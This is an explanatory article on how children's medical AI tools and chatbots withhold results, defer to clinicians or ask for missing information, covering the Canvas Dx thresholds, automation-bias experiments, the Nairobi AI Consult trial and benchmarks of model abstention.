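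The maker should also test new thresholds on children whose data it did not use to choose them, and specialists should assess those children directly. Results for separate groups matter too, because accuracy can differ between them. In the validation study, 12 of 20 positive results in girls (60%) were correct, compared with 51 of 58 in boys (88%). The girls' figure is below the minimum for the whole group, although its 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%.

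Age is harder to judge because the results conflict. In the validation study, specificity was 67% in children under three and 88% in older ones. Among the 254 prescriptions, it was 90% in children under four and 67% in those over four. The age bands differ, and the prescription figures come from only 31 younger and 18 older children. Cognoa would need data from many more children before it could safely set different thresholds for different ages.

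Doctors need to know when a threshold changes, since the same score could be indeterminate in March and positive in April. The 2021 rules for this class of device require the labelling to explain how the maker determined its thresholds. Each report should also carry the software version, the date of the current thresholds and a table of results that includes the abstentions. Without that information, a doctor comparing an old report with a new one can't tell whether a different result reflects a change in the child or in the software.

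### Testing again and waiting for more data

A family with an indeterminate result may want to repeat the test. This is reasonable if the video was poor, or if a year has passed and the child has developed. But repeating the test until it gives a definite result would remove much of the protection that comes from withholding unclear results.

In the validation study, 5% of non-autistic children got a false positive and 18% a correct negative. If every family repeated the test until it got a positive or negative result, and each repeat was random with those same probabilities, 21% of non-autistic children would end up with a false positive. The true rise would probably be smaller, because the same child tends to produce similar answers each time. A maker could limit it further by setting a minimum interval between tests and showing earlier results in the report.

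Some tools can wait without asking the family to do anything. Duke Autism Center's *Researchers Seek Sweet Spot for Early and Accurate Autism Alerts* describes a method that uses health records to decide whether there is enough evidence to alert a clinician or it is better to wait. The researchers used the records of 29,357 children. The method also has to allow for children who left the health system too early for anyone to know whether they would later be diagnosed.

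Waiting is less of a problem here than in a clinic where a worried parent expects an answer, because the system can check the record again after the next visit. But if the system shows nothing while it waits, a doctor can't distinguish a child whose records are reassuring from one who has hardly any records. The screen should show that the second child has no result yet, especially if the child has missed appointments.

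### Deferral learned in training

A threshold reflects how uncertain the software is, but not whether the person who receives the case will do better. Developers can instead train the software to choose between giving a result and passing the case to a clinician, an approach researchers call learning to defer.

The training data must include each child's correct diagnosis and the diagnosis that a clinician made without the software. If the software gives a wrong result, the training procedure adds a penalty of 1. If it defers, the procedure adds a small cost *c* for the clinician's time, plus a penalty of 1 if the clinician was wrong. The best policy is then to defer a child with findings *x* when

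e_software(x) > e_clinician(x) + c

where each *e* is the probability of an error for children with those findings. The table gives two invented children. The threshold rule defers any case in which the software has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, and the learned rule uses a cost of 3%.

| Child | Software's chance of error | Clinician's chance of error | Threshold rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
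| A | 30% | 45% | Defer | Give result |
| B | 10% | 2% | Give result | Defer |

If the estimates are right, the learned rule makes an error less likely for both children. The threshold rule sends A to a clinician who is more likely to be wrong than the AI, and it doesn't send B to a clinician who would almost certainly be right.

But the chance of error depends on the clinician. A family doctor might be wrong about A 45% of the time and a developmental paediatrician 10% of the time, so A should go to the paediatrician. A rule trained on family doctors' decisions would leave the case with the software. The software therefore needs separate estimates for each kind of clinician who might receive the child, and those estimates become outdated when staff change or gain experience.

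The necessary data are hard to collect. In the analysis of prescriptions, the prescribing clinician's final diagnosis was available for only 39 of the 94 indeterminate cases. It matched the specialist panel's diagnosis in 30 of those 39 (77%). Such figures could in principle help a developer estimate how accurately clinicians diagnose difficult cases, but 39 cases are far too few to show how that accuracy varies with a child's age, sex and other conditions. The clinicians had also already seen the software's report.

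Even the correct diagnosis is uncertain in autism. In the validation study, the first reviewing specialist disagreed with the diagnosing specialist about 21% of the children. For a third of the children the study counted as false positives, one of the specialists had diagnosed autism. A learned rule would treat the majority's decision as the truth and could learn to favour clinicians who share the majority's habits.

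Both methods can fail on patients unlike those in the training data. Software trained on adults may see an enlarged heart in a healthy toddler and be wrong with high confidence. The score then falls outside the two thresholds, so the software does not abstain. A learned rule could fail in the same way. If the software was better than radiologists at recognising enlarged hearts in the rule's adult training cases, the rule would probably leave the toddler's case to the software too, because it has no examples of how either performs on toddlers.

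The learned rule can fail in more ways than thresholds can, because it relies on estimates of two error rates and both can change at a new hospital. It is also harder to repair. A hospital that uses thresholds can recalibrate the probabilities and adjust the two thresholds using only the children's scores and confirmed diagnoses. To retrain a learned rule, it would also need independent decisions by its own clinicians on the same children.

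Two thresholds are therefore the better choice at present for most children's diagnostic tools. Learned deferral could suit a large hospital network that has enough cases in each age group and records clinicians' decisions before they see the software's result. Neither method replaces the earlier checks on age, medical history and image quality.

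## What clinicians do when the software hands a case back

Most estimates of the benefit of abstention assume that when the software withholds a result, the clinician decides exactly as if the software did not exist. Researchers usually test abstention by simulation, using old cases for which they have both the software's results and clinicians' unaided decisions. Where the software would have abstained, they count the unaided decision. If clinicians working alone get 62% of some difficult decisions right, the simulation uses 62% as their accuracy when the software hands those cases back. Learned deferral relies on the same assumption, because it estimates a clinician's chance of error from decisions made without the software.

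### An experiment on abstention

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read written case descriptions based on 45 real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them. The clinicians made separate decisions about whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

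Each clinician treated three patients without software and then six with it. For those six, 125 randomly assigned clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for every disease, even when the score was wrong. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong score. Before they could continue, they had to tick a box confirming that the message implied no opinion about the disease and that they should make their own assessment.

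The table covers the decisions for which the researchers had marked the software's prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No software | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but did not prevent any of the extra missed treatments. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 31 on their own and 42 when the software abstained, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but this change was not statistically significant, so researchers who measured only accuracy could have concluded that abstention was harmless.

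Jabbour and colleagues suggest two causes. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, despite the box they had ticked. They may also have thought the diseases with a visible score were more likely because those diseases came to mind more easily. The figures fit the first explanation well. When the software wrongly rated a disease unlikely in a patient who had it, clinicians who saw that score missed 41% of the needed treatments, almost the same share as those who saw only the message.

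The second explanation applies only to software that reports on several conditions and withholds some of the results. For example, a chest X-ray program might report fluid around a child's lungs but withhold its result for pneumonia. Canvas Dx, the autism aid, gives one result or none, so there is no other score to distract the doctor. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation study with this all-or-nothing design, where abstention did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

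Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software in their practice, the rate of missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points when the software abstained, compared with 13 points among the other 181. Experience with such software may teach clinicians what an abstention means. But the experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally. Longer medical training did not offer the same protection, as missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and by 10 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

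The experiment used vignettes, and clinicians may take more care with real patients. The rule for withholding was nearly ideal, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. Real software would let some wrong predictions through and withhold many more correct ones. Every clinician worked without software first, so tiredness could have added to the later errors, but it would not explain why unneeded treatments returned to their original level. None of the patients was a child, and COPD is a disease of adults.

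Abstention may also affect how people treat the advice that follows it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied 455 members of the public who made eight personal-finance decisions with AI advice. One group saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions, while the other always received advice. Among people who considered themselves financially skilled, those who had seen the software abstain later accepted 53% of its recommendations, compared with 38% for those who always received advice. Among the rest, acceptance was 68% with abstentions and 73% without.

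An experienced paediatrician might likewise listen more to software that sometimes abstains, while a less confident doctor might listen less. This extrapolates a long way from personal finance. The software that always gave advice also advised some people to swap a good choice for an equally good one, which could have irritated the more confident ones.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, such as following wrong advice, and errors of omission, such as failing to act without a prompt, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026). The extra missed treatments after the software abstains look like errors of omission.

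Most experiments measure errors of commission, and some have found large effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

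Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden to diagnose 21 photographs of children's eardrums as showing a normal eardrum, an acute infection, or fluid without an acute infection. The participants then saw the same photographs again with probabilities that they believed came from an AI. One of the researchers had invented the probabilities, and for three photographs the wrong diagnosis had the highest one.

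| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (18 photographs) | 67% correct | 83% correct |
| AI wrong (3 photographs) | 41% correct | 25% correct |

Participants gave 322 correct answers for the three misleading photographs without the AI, and abandoned 174 of them (54%) after seeing its advice. Where the AI was right, they corrected 784 of their 1,530 mistakes (51%), so they seem to have followed bad advice about as readily as good advice. The 51% may be too low, because the paper's counts imply a final accuracy of 78% for the photographs where the AI was right, but the paper reports 83% elsewhere.

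Participants' average confidence was 3.2 out of 6 both before and after the wrong advice. Doctors with at least 11 years' experience did better than the others, but their accuracy on the misleading photographs still fell from 56% to 36%. The experiment used only three such photographs, which were harder than the rest even without the AI. Everyone saw the AI version second. A second look might improve accuracy a little, but it would hardly explain a fall.

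In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees whether children described in real records needed an autism evaluation. Their software underlines behaviours that match the official criteria and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees got all four of their decisions wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right. These ten decisions are far too few to measure the difference between the groups. Participants were about as confident with wrong suggestions as with right ones, even though they could see the evidence the software had used.

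In one of these cases, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and four of the six people who saw its suggestion agreed with it. But three of the six who worked without the software also missed the diagnosis, so hurried reading may explain much of the result.

Clinicians don't always follow the software. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), when readers' first answer was right and the software's was wrong, they switched in 24 of 102 assessments (24%), less than half the rate in the eardrum study. Specialists may be especially willing to disagree. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of brittle bone disease, counted 86 findings on which at least five radiologists disagreed with the software. The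 radiologists were right about 76. The count excludes software errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so it doesn't show how often they were misled.

### Confidence figures and explanations

Clinicians may accept a wrong result even when the software shows how uncertain it is. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells and saw an uncertainty score with each prediction. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, which were falsely reassuring.

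People can also misunderstand the figure. The software in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) showed a value near 0% when a prediction was close to the cut-off between two answers, and participants may have thought this meant the prediction was almost certainly wrong. The study also recommends measuring over-reliance separately for missed cases and false alarms, which is how Jabbour and colleagues found the rise in missed treatments.

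Explanations have had mixed effects. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the software's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations that compared parts of each image with earlier scans reduced the error slightly further, to 14.3 days, but this further drop could be due to chance.

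On average, the explanations made clinicians slightly more confident without significantly changing how much they relied on the software, but individual responses varied widely. One clinician's rate of agreement with the software rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, such as age or clinical experience, predicted who would benefit.

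Neither experiment on children's cases varied the displayed confidence or compared results with and without an explanation, so makers of paediatric software have to test their own displays.

### A tool that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi

With AI Consult, the clinician assesses the patient first and the software then comments on the assessment, which reverses the usual order. Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic records. Its users are clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. As an officer types notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks them automatically. A green signal means the tool has found no problem, yellow means a minor issue and red means a critical concern. The officer can accept, change or ignore the advice.

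Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credited the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, according to Devex.

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

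The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool. The two groups had very different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients in the AI group but only 401 in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

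In a sample of 2,000 visits, expert reviewers gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans that officers had recorded with the tool. Better records might eventually lead to better health, but this trial doesn't show that they did. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study's design or analysis. Newer models may do better than the May 2025 version of GPT-4o.

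Clinicians often did not fully follow the advice in red alerts. The experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of this advice and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Under-reliance was therefore a bigger problem here than following bad advice. A more forceful alert might have helped, though it would probably have done more harm in the eardrum experiment.

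Children made up 38% of the patients (3,553 of 9,347), and 2,156 of them were under five. The researchers found no sign that the tool's effect varied with age. But if treatment failed as often in children as in patients overall, it failed in only about 75 children, too few to detect a moderate difference. The tool made no clear difference to the diagnosis of acute malnutrition in children under five. Officers recorded it in 49 of 130 eligible children with the tool and 43 of 120 without it. The trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care.

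None of the three colours indicates an abstention. If an officer sees a coughing two-year-old and does not record how fast the child is breathing, a green signal could mean that the notes are reassuring or that they contain too little to raise a concern. A fourth signal, such as grey for "not enough information to check", would remove that ambiguity and could show which measurement is missing.

### What a handover should contain

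A handover to the clinician should include the reason the software withheld a result, the missing information, a neutral statement about the condition concerned, a named recipient and a time limit. The examples below are for a hypothetical program that has read a child's chest X-ray and reported fluid around the lungs, but has withheld its result for pneumonia.

| Part of the handover | Poor version | Better version |
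|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Unable to process" | "The lower left lung is outside the image." |
| Missing information | Nothing | "An image of the whole chest. No oxygen level on record." |
| Neutral statement | A blank beside "Pneumonia" | "Pneumonia not assessed. This is not a negative result." |
| Recipient | "Refer to specialist" | "Dr Amin, on-call paediatrician" |
| Time limit | "As soon as possible" | "Review by 16:00 today. If nobody accepts by then, the system pages the consultant." |

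The neutral statement has to be true, so its wording should depend on why the software abstained. If part of the lung is missing from the image, the software has no basis for an opinion about that part. If the child's score falls between two thresholds, the abstention carries some information, as it did in the main Canvas Dx study, and the handover should give the share of such children who had the condition.

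Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that a well-worded message won't be enough alone, because clinicians missed more treatments even after confirming that they understood the message. The software could also ask the doctor to record a judgement on pneumonia before closing the case. This would take a few seconds and make the withheld condition harder to forget. It is a reasonable precaution but needs its own trial, since a busy doctor might simply click "unlikely".

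The message should also avoid suggesting a treatment. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* cites a study in which people agreed with AI more often when it gave instructions than when it presented the information neutrally. If the program declines to say whether a child has pneumonia but adds "treat as viral", it has still given the doctor a diagnosis.

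A children's hospital in Leipzig already has a good system for checking difficult X-rays without AI. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (Deffaa, Pape and colleagues, 2026) describes how junior surgeons interpret the images at night and can call a consultant. At least two paediatric radiologists review every image the next day, and the hospital recalls the child if necessary. Each case therefore has a designated reviewer and a deadline, even if the junior surgeon has no doubts.

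The researchers added software that labelled each image "definite fracture", "possible fracture" or "no fracture". Junior doctors called a consultant in 12.5% of cases with the software and 14.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures cover all 667 children, so they don't show what doctors did after the label "possible fracture". The next-day review led to a corrected diagnosis in 5.7% of cases with the software and 8.6% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance. Local server and network failures made the software unavailable on about 16 days, but the review continued. A clinic should be able to hand over a child in the same way when its software is down.

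### Waiting for a paediatric specialist

A deadline is useful only if the clinicians receiving the case have time to meet it. Suppose family doctors test 50 children a month with an autism aid, and the local specialist clinic can assess 20. In the Canvas Dx validation study, 32% of children got a determinate result. At that rate, 34 children a month would get no result. If all of them went to the clinic, the queue would grow by 14 a month and reach 168 after a year, more than eight months' work. At the 63% rate from the first prescriptions, about 19 children a month would need an appointment and no queue would form. Some children with a positive result would also need a specialist.

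A clinic should make this calculation before it starts using the tool. If the wait already exceeds a year, as it did at the Washington clinic, the handover should include an earlier date for the family doctor to see the child again. In the meantime, the doctor can arrange a hearing test or speech therapy, neither of which requires an autism diagnosis. The doctor can also check whether the child has lost any skills, which could justify an earlier specialist appointment. A child who may be seriously ill should not join this queue.

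### What families are told

In the Nairobi trial, researchers told patients or their guardians during consent that clinicians would use a tool that included AI. Young people aged 12 to 18 also gave their own agreement. Patients never saw the tool's screen, and satisfaction was the same in both groups. This suggests that a tool can work in the background without disturbing the consultation, but it doesn't show how a parent reacts when told that the software could not give a result.

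Parents may worry about AI even if they welcome it. In a survey of 650 families at the Leipzig hospital, 82% viewed AI positively as a support for clinicians, but 61% reported some anxiety about AI in medicine. Only 13% thought it could replace doctors in the medium term. A doctor can truthfully tell worried families that a person will make the decision if the clinic has arranged for someone to do so.

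The conversation should cover why there is no result, who will decide next and when the family will hear from them. For the invented X-ray, the doctor might say, "The computer couldn't check for pneumonia because part of the chest is missing from the picture. I'm examining her for it now, and Dr Amin will look at the X-ray by four o'clock." The parents also need clear advice on which changes in the child need urgent help, and a phone number to call if they hear nothing, because a message in the clinic's software won't reach them at home.

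### Who is responsible

In the Nairobi trial, the treating clinicians kept full responsibility for their decisions, including referrals. This is simple and makes sense for decisions about a particular child, since only the clinician can examine the child. But a clinician can't correct a confusing message that makes every user more likely to miss an illness, or create specialist appointments where there are none. The maker should be responsible for testing how people respond to the software's abstentions, and the clinic for making sure that someone can take the cases it hands back.

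Regulators may not check either of these things. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so Penda and the researchers were responsible for the design of the alerts.

Responsibility is most likely to lapse after a case is sent but before anyone accepts it. The family doctor may think the specialist has taken over when the specialist has not yet opened the message. A clinic can prevent this with a rule that the sender remains responsible until the recipient accepts the case, although courts may divide legal liability differently. The system should record when each step happened and give a staff member a daily list of cases nobody has accepted.

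## When a chatbot should answer, ask or decline

A handover works only if a clinician is available to take the case. A parent who asks a chatbot about a sick toddler at midnight may have nobody else to ask until morning, and the reply may determine whether the child sees a doctor.

A general chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and writes its answers one fragment at a time. It accepts any question in any wording, whereas retinal software can't receive a question about a rash. A parent may not mention the child's age, or may write "my baby" about a two-year-old. Canvas Dx, the autism aid, withholds a result when a score falls between two thresholds, but a chatbot has no such score or built-in stopping point and can always produce a plausible reply. Training a model to stop and ask makes it more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it.

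This openness also makes chatbots hard to test. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual tests on a representative sample. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists several alternatives, including standardised patient interactions. For a children's tool, a tester could play a parent who leaves out the child's age and see whether the chatbot asks for it.

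### The nearest thing to an authorised chatbot

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device using generative AI. In March 2026 the FDA gave a patient app from RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, which can speed up a review but doesn't authorise the company to sell the app.

UpDoc's diabetes app complicates that finding. On 25 June 2026 the company announced that FDA had cleared the app, which it called the first cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, identifies it as an app that FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) treats the match as less certain, because UpDoc could have been announcing a newer clearance.

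FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the December clearance describes a conversation service that collects blood glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. Separate software then uses fixed rules to calculate the insulin instructions, within limits the patient's clinician set. The summary never mentions a language model. UpDoc tested whether people could use the app safely but submitted no clinical studies.

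The language model therefore doesn't choose the dose, which may be why MedTech Dive still found no regulated use of generative AI in September. The app is only for adults with type 2 diabetes and doesn't diagnose anything. As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorised a language model to diagnose children or adults.

UpDoc's design could still suit software for children. Innolitics points out that with fixed dosing rules, the main danger is that the language model will pass on the wrong facts rather than invent a dose. In a tool for parents, the model could use the conversation to fill in a form with the child's age, temperature and symptoms, and a fixed rule could stop the process for any child outside the tested ages. If the parent never gave an age, the field would be empty, and ordinary software can reliably detect that.

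### When a question is worth asking

A chatbot with an incomplete story can answer anyway, ask for a missing fact or defer to a clinician. Questions have a cost, because a worried parent may give up after the tenth. Asking is worthwhile if

L_now − L_after > q

Here *L_now* is the expected harm from the best advice available without the missing fact, *L_after* is the average expected harm once the parent has supplied it, and *q* is the burden of asking.

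Suppose 1,000 parents report a fever and a rash, and 100 of the children are under three months old. Ten of those babies and nine of the 900 older children need urgent care. Staying at home does 100 units of harm to a child who needs urgent care, and an unnecessary trip to hospital does 2. A chatbot that doesn't know the ages must give every family the same advice. Keeping all the children at home does 1,900 units of harm, and sending them all to hospital does 1,962. If the chatbot asks for the age, it can send only the babies. Their unnecessary trips do 180 units of harm, and keeping the nine older children who need urgent care at home does 900. The total is 1,080, so asking prevents an average of 0.82 units of harm per family compared with keeping everyone at home. The chatbot should ask about warning signs next, because the answers might identify some of those nine children.

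In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (October 2026), Yang and Wu had three models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra) choose whether to diagnose, ask for more evidence or defer. They used 50 synthetic cases covering 49 conditions. Each model saw every case with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence, making 200 tests per model. The models were not told how much evidence was missing. A model that chose to ask could select one unseen item, and then had to diagnose or defer.

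At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 tests. When the models had all the available evidence, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen still asked for more in half of them. GPT deferred more often than Gemini. A family could therefore get a diagnosis, a question or a referral for the same illness, depending on which chatbot they used.

The researchers also ran Qwen on the same 200 tests without the option to ask. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the paper's percentages.

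| Qwen's result | Could answer or abstain | Could answer, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the option to ask, Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. In 25 of the 92 tests without a diagnosis, it had asked for more information when it had already seen everything. About five of the 37 diagnoses it made immediately were wrong, compared with 25 of the 71 it made after asking. The cases it asked about were probably harder, and one more fact was often not enough. Qwen should have deferred more of them.

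Qwen's choice of question made little difference. It reached the correct diagnosis in 46 of 105 tests with the item it selected, compared with 40 when the researchers revealed a random item, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang and Wu also cite MediQ, an earlier benchmark in which telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

The study can't show which action was right in each test, because nobody had judged when a clinician would have asked or deferred. The researchers also told the models that this was a benchmark and not patient care, and turned off GPT's extended reasoning. The sample record they print begins with the patient's age and sex, so the study doesn't show whether a chatbot would ask for an age that a parent had left out.

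### How often models abstain

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, January 2026) tested Llama, Phi, Qwen, Gemma and GPT models on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical examinations. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-4.1. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to remove the most important fact from each question, and added an option to abstain.

People then reviewed 49 of the altered questions for the Qwen models and judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of them. The model abstained on five of those 38 (13%) and on two of the other 11, so five of its seven abstentions (71%) were appropriate.

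A model that abstained at random would have done about as well as the 71%, because abstaining was right for 78% of the questions. The 13% and 71% figures are also imprecise because there were so few questions. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 4% to 28% and from 29% to 96%, respectively. The models may also have abstained less because they were instructed to make their "best effort" to choose the correct answer.

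Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples barely changed how often the models abstained, and Qwen abstained slightly less often in thinking mode. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. A company therefore can't assume that a model with higher medical exam scores will also be better at recognising when a parent has given it too little information.

Some newer models do ask for missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) tested models on 1,362 patient-safety incident reports, each missing a necessary fact. The main Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models asked roughly one question per case. Three models specialised for medicine almost never asked, and Llama-3.1-8B asked four or more questions in most cases but seldom asked about the missing fact. The result is a warning against choosing a chatbot because its maker calls it medical, although sorting incident reports differs from diagnosing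 a child.

More information can also make a model less careful. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked 1,500 questions whose answers were not in the patient's record.

| Model | Abstained with last visit only | Abstained with full record |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet | 93% | 75% |

A long record probably contains more details that resemble an answer, so a parent who pastes in four years of a child's history could get a more confident answer to a question that the history doesn't settle. In a 2026 survey by the health-policy group KFF, 41% of those who used AI for health information had uploaded test results, doctors' notes or similar material.

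Measurements of this behaviour depend partly on who grades it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that models' apparent safety changed depending on whether a human or a model from the same provider judged them. A company that uses its own model to grade its chatbot should therefore have people check a sample of the grades.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A researcher with access to a model's internal probabilities can calculate its confidence in each diagnosis on a list. The probability of writing a diagnosis *c*, made up of text fragments *f₁*, *f₂* and so on, is

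P(c) = p(f₁) × p(f₂ | f₁) × p(f₃ | f₁, f₂) × …

Dividing each *P(c)* by the total for the whole list makes the values add up to 1, but the result still depends on wording. If a model gives "viral rash" 35%, "hives" 30% and "urticaria" 25%, viral rash ranks first, even though hives and urticaria are the same condition and together have 55%.

A user can't normally see these probabilities but can ask the chatbot how sure it is. The chatbot then writes a number the same way it writes any other text. Another method is to ask the same question ten times and count how often the answer is the same, but a model that repeats a mistake will look certain.

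Tang and Chen review studies of medical models and conclude that neither a model's stated confidence nor its text probabilities reveal much about whether an answer is right. They attribute this partly to the later stages of training, which improve accuracy but inflate confidence. Machcha and colleagues, who are more optimistic, built conformal sets from the models' probabilities and found that larger sets generally went with lower accuracy, though GPT-4.1 was sometimes an exception. But this pattern is across models and test conditions, so it doesn't show that the sets can be used to identify which child's diagnosis is wrong. The method can't be used with OpenAI's reasoning models because the company doesn't release their probabilities.

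If a chatbot tells a parent it is "90% sure" that a rash is harmless, that figure is not based on a comparison group of similar children. Until its maker has checked such figures against real diagnoses, the chatbot would do better to explain which facts support its answer and which are missing.

### Checking a case against medical guidelines

Asking a model what evidence it lacks may work better than asking how confident it is. Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KnowGuard*, built a system on GPT-4 that looks for gaps in four steps:

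1. The developers turn more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines into a network of about 22,000 medical terms and over 100,000 links between them, such as a link between a drug and a side effect.
2. After each reply from the patient, the system retrieves facts that relate to the reply or connect to facts it has already found.
3. It ranks each fact by the score (0.2 × similarity + 0.6 × relevance + 0.35 × connection) × group. The first two terms measure how closely the fact fits the latest reply, and the third how well it connects to earlier facts. The group factor is 1.15 if the fact comes from guidance for the patient's population, such as adolescents, and 1 otherwise.
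4. GPT-4 reads the highest-ranked facts and decides whether to diagnose or ask another question.

The researchers tested this against other ways of deciding when to stop asking, using 3,061 cases in which a second program played the patient. The table averages the results from their three sets of cases. In each method, the model also wrote out its reasons and compared several of its own answers.

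| How the model decides | Correct answers | Turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judgement | 69% | 13.0 |
| Confidence score from 1 to 5 | 61% | 4.1 |
| Confidence level with a description | 64% | 5.7 |
| Full documents to read | 58% | 2.6 |
| KnowGuard | 73% | 5.7 |

The paper's headline figures, 3.9 percentage points more accuracy and 7.3 fewer turns, come from comparing KnowGuard only with the yes-or-no judgement. The described confidence levels are a fairer comparison because that method took the same number of turns as KnowGuard. KnowGuard was almost nine percentage points more accurate. The model stopped asking questions much sooner when it scored its own confidence from 1 to 5, which fits the evidence that language models are overconfident.

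The group factor is the part most relevant to children. Without it, diagnostic accuracy hardly changed, but conversations in two of the three sets took one or two more turns. The factor therefore helped the system find the right guidance sooner.

KnowGuard still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Each turn requires extra searches and calls to the model, and the paper doesn't report how long these take or what they cost. When KnowGuard abstains, it only asks another question and never passes the case to a clinician. Every conversation began with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, so KnowGuard never had to ask a child's age, the question that matters most in children's care.

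Developers can also train the model itself to decline unanswerable questions and state what information is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes one such model. In one medical example, other models assumed details that the question didn't give and chose a diagnosis, while Abstain-R1 said what was missing. One example doesn't show how often this works, but telling a parent what is missing is far more useful than just refusing to answer.

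### How families use chatbots

Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) found that a quarter of US adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026) found that 83% of parents of children under 18 use AI for medical information, compared with 52% of other adults. Age probably explains part of that gap, because parents of young children are fairly young. The Merck survey also asked about parents' own symptoms, so the 83% doesn't show how many ask about a child.

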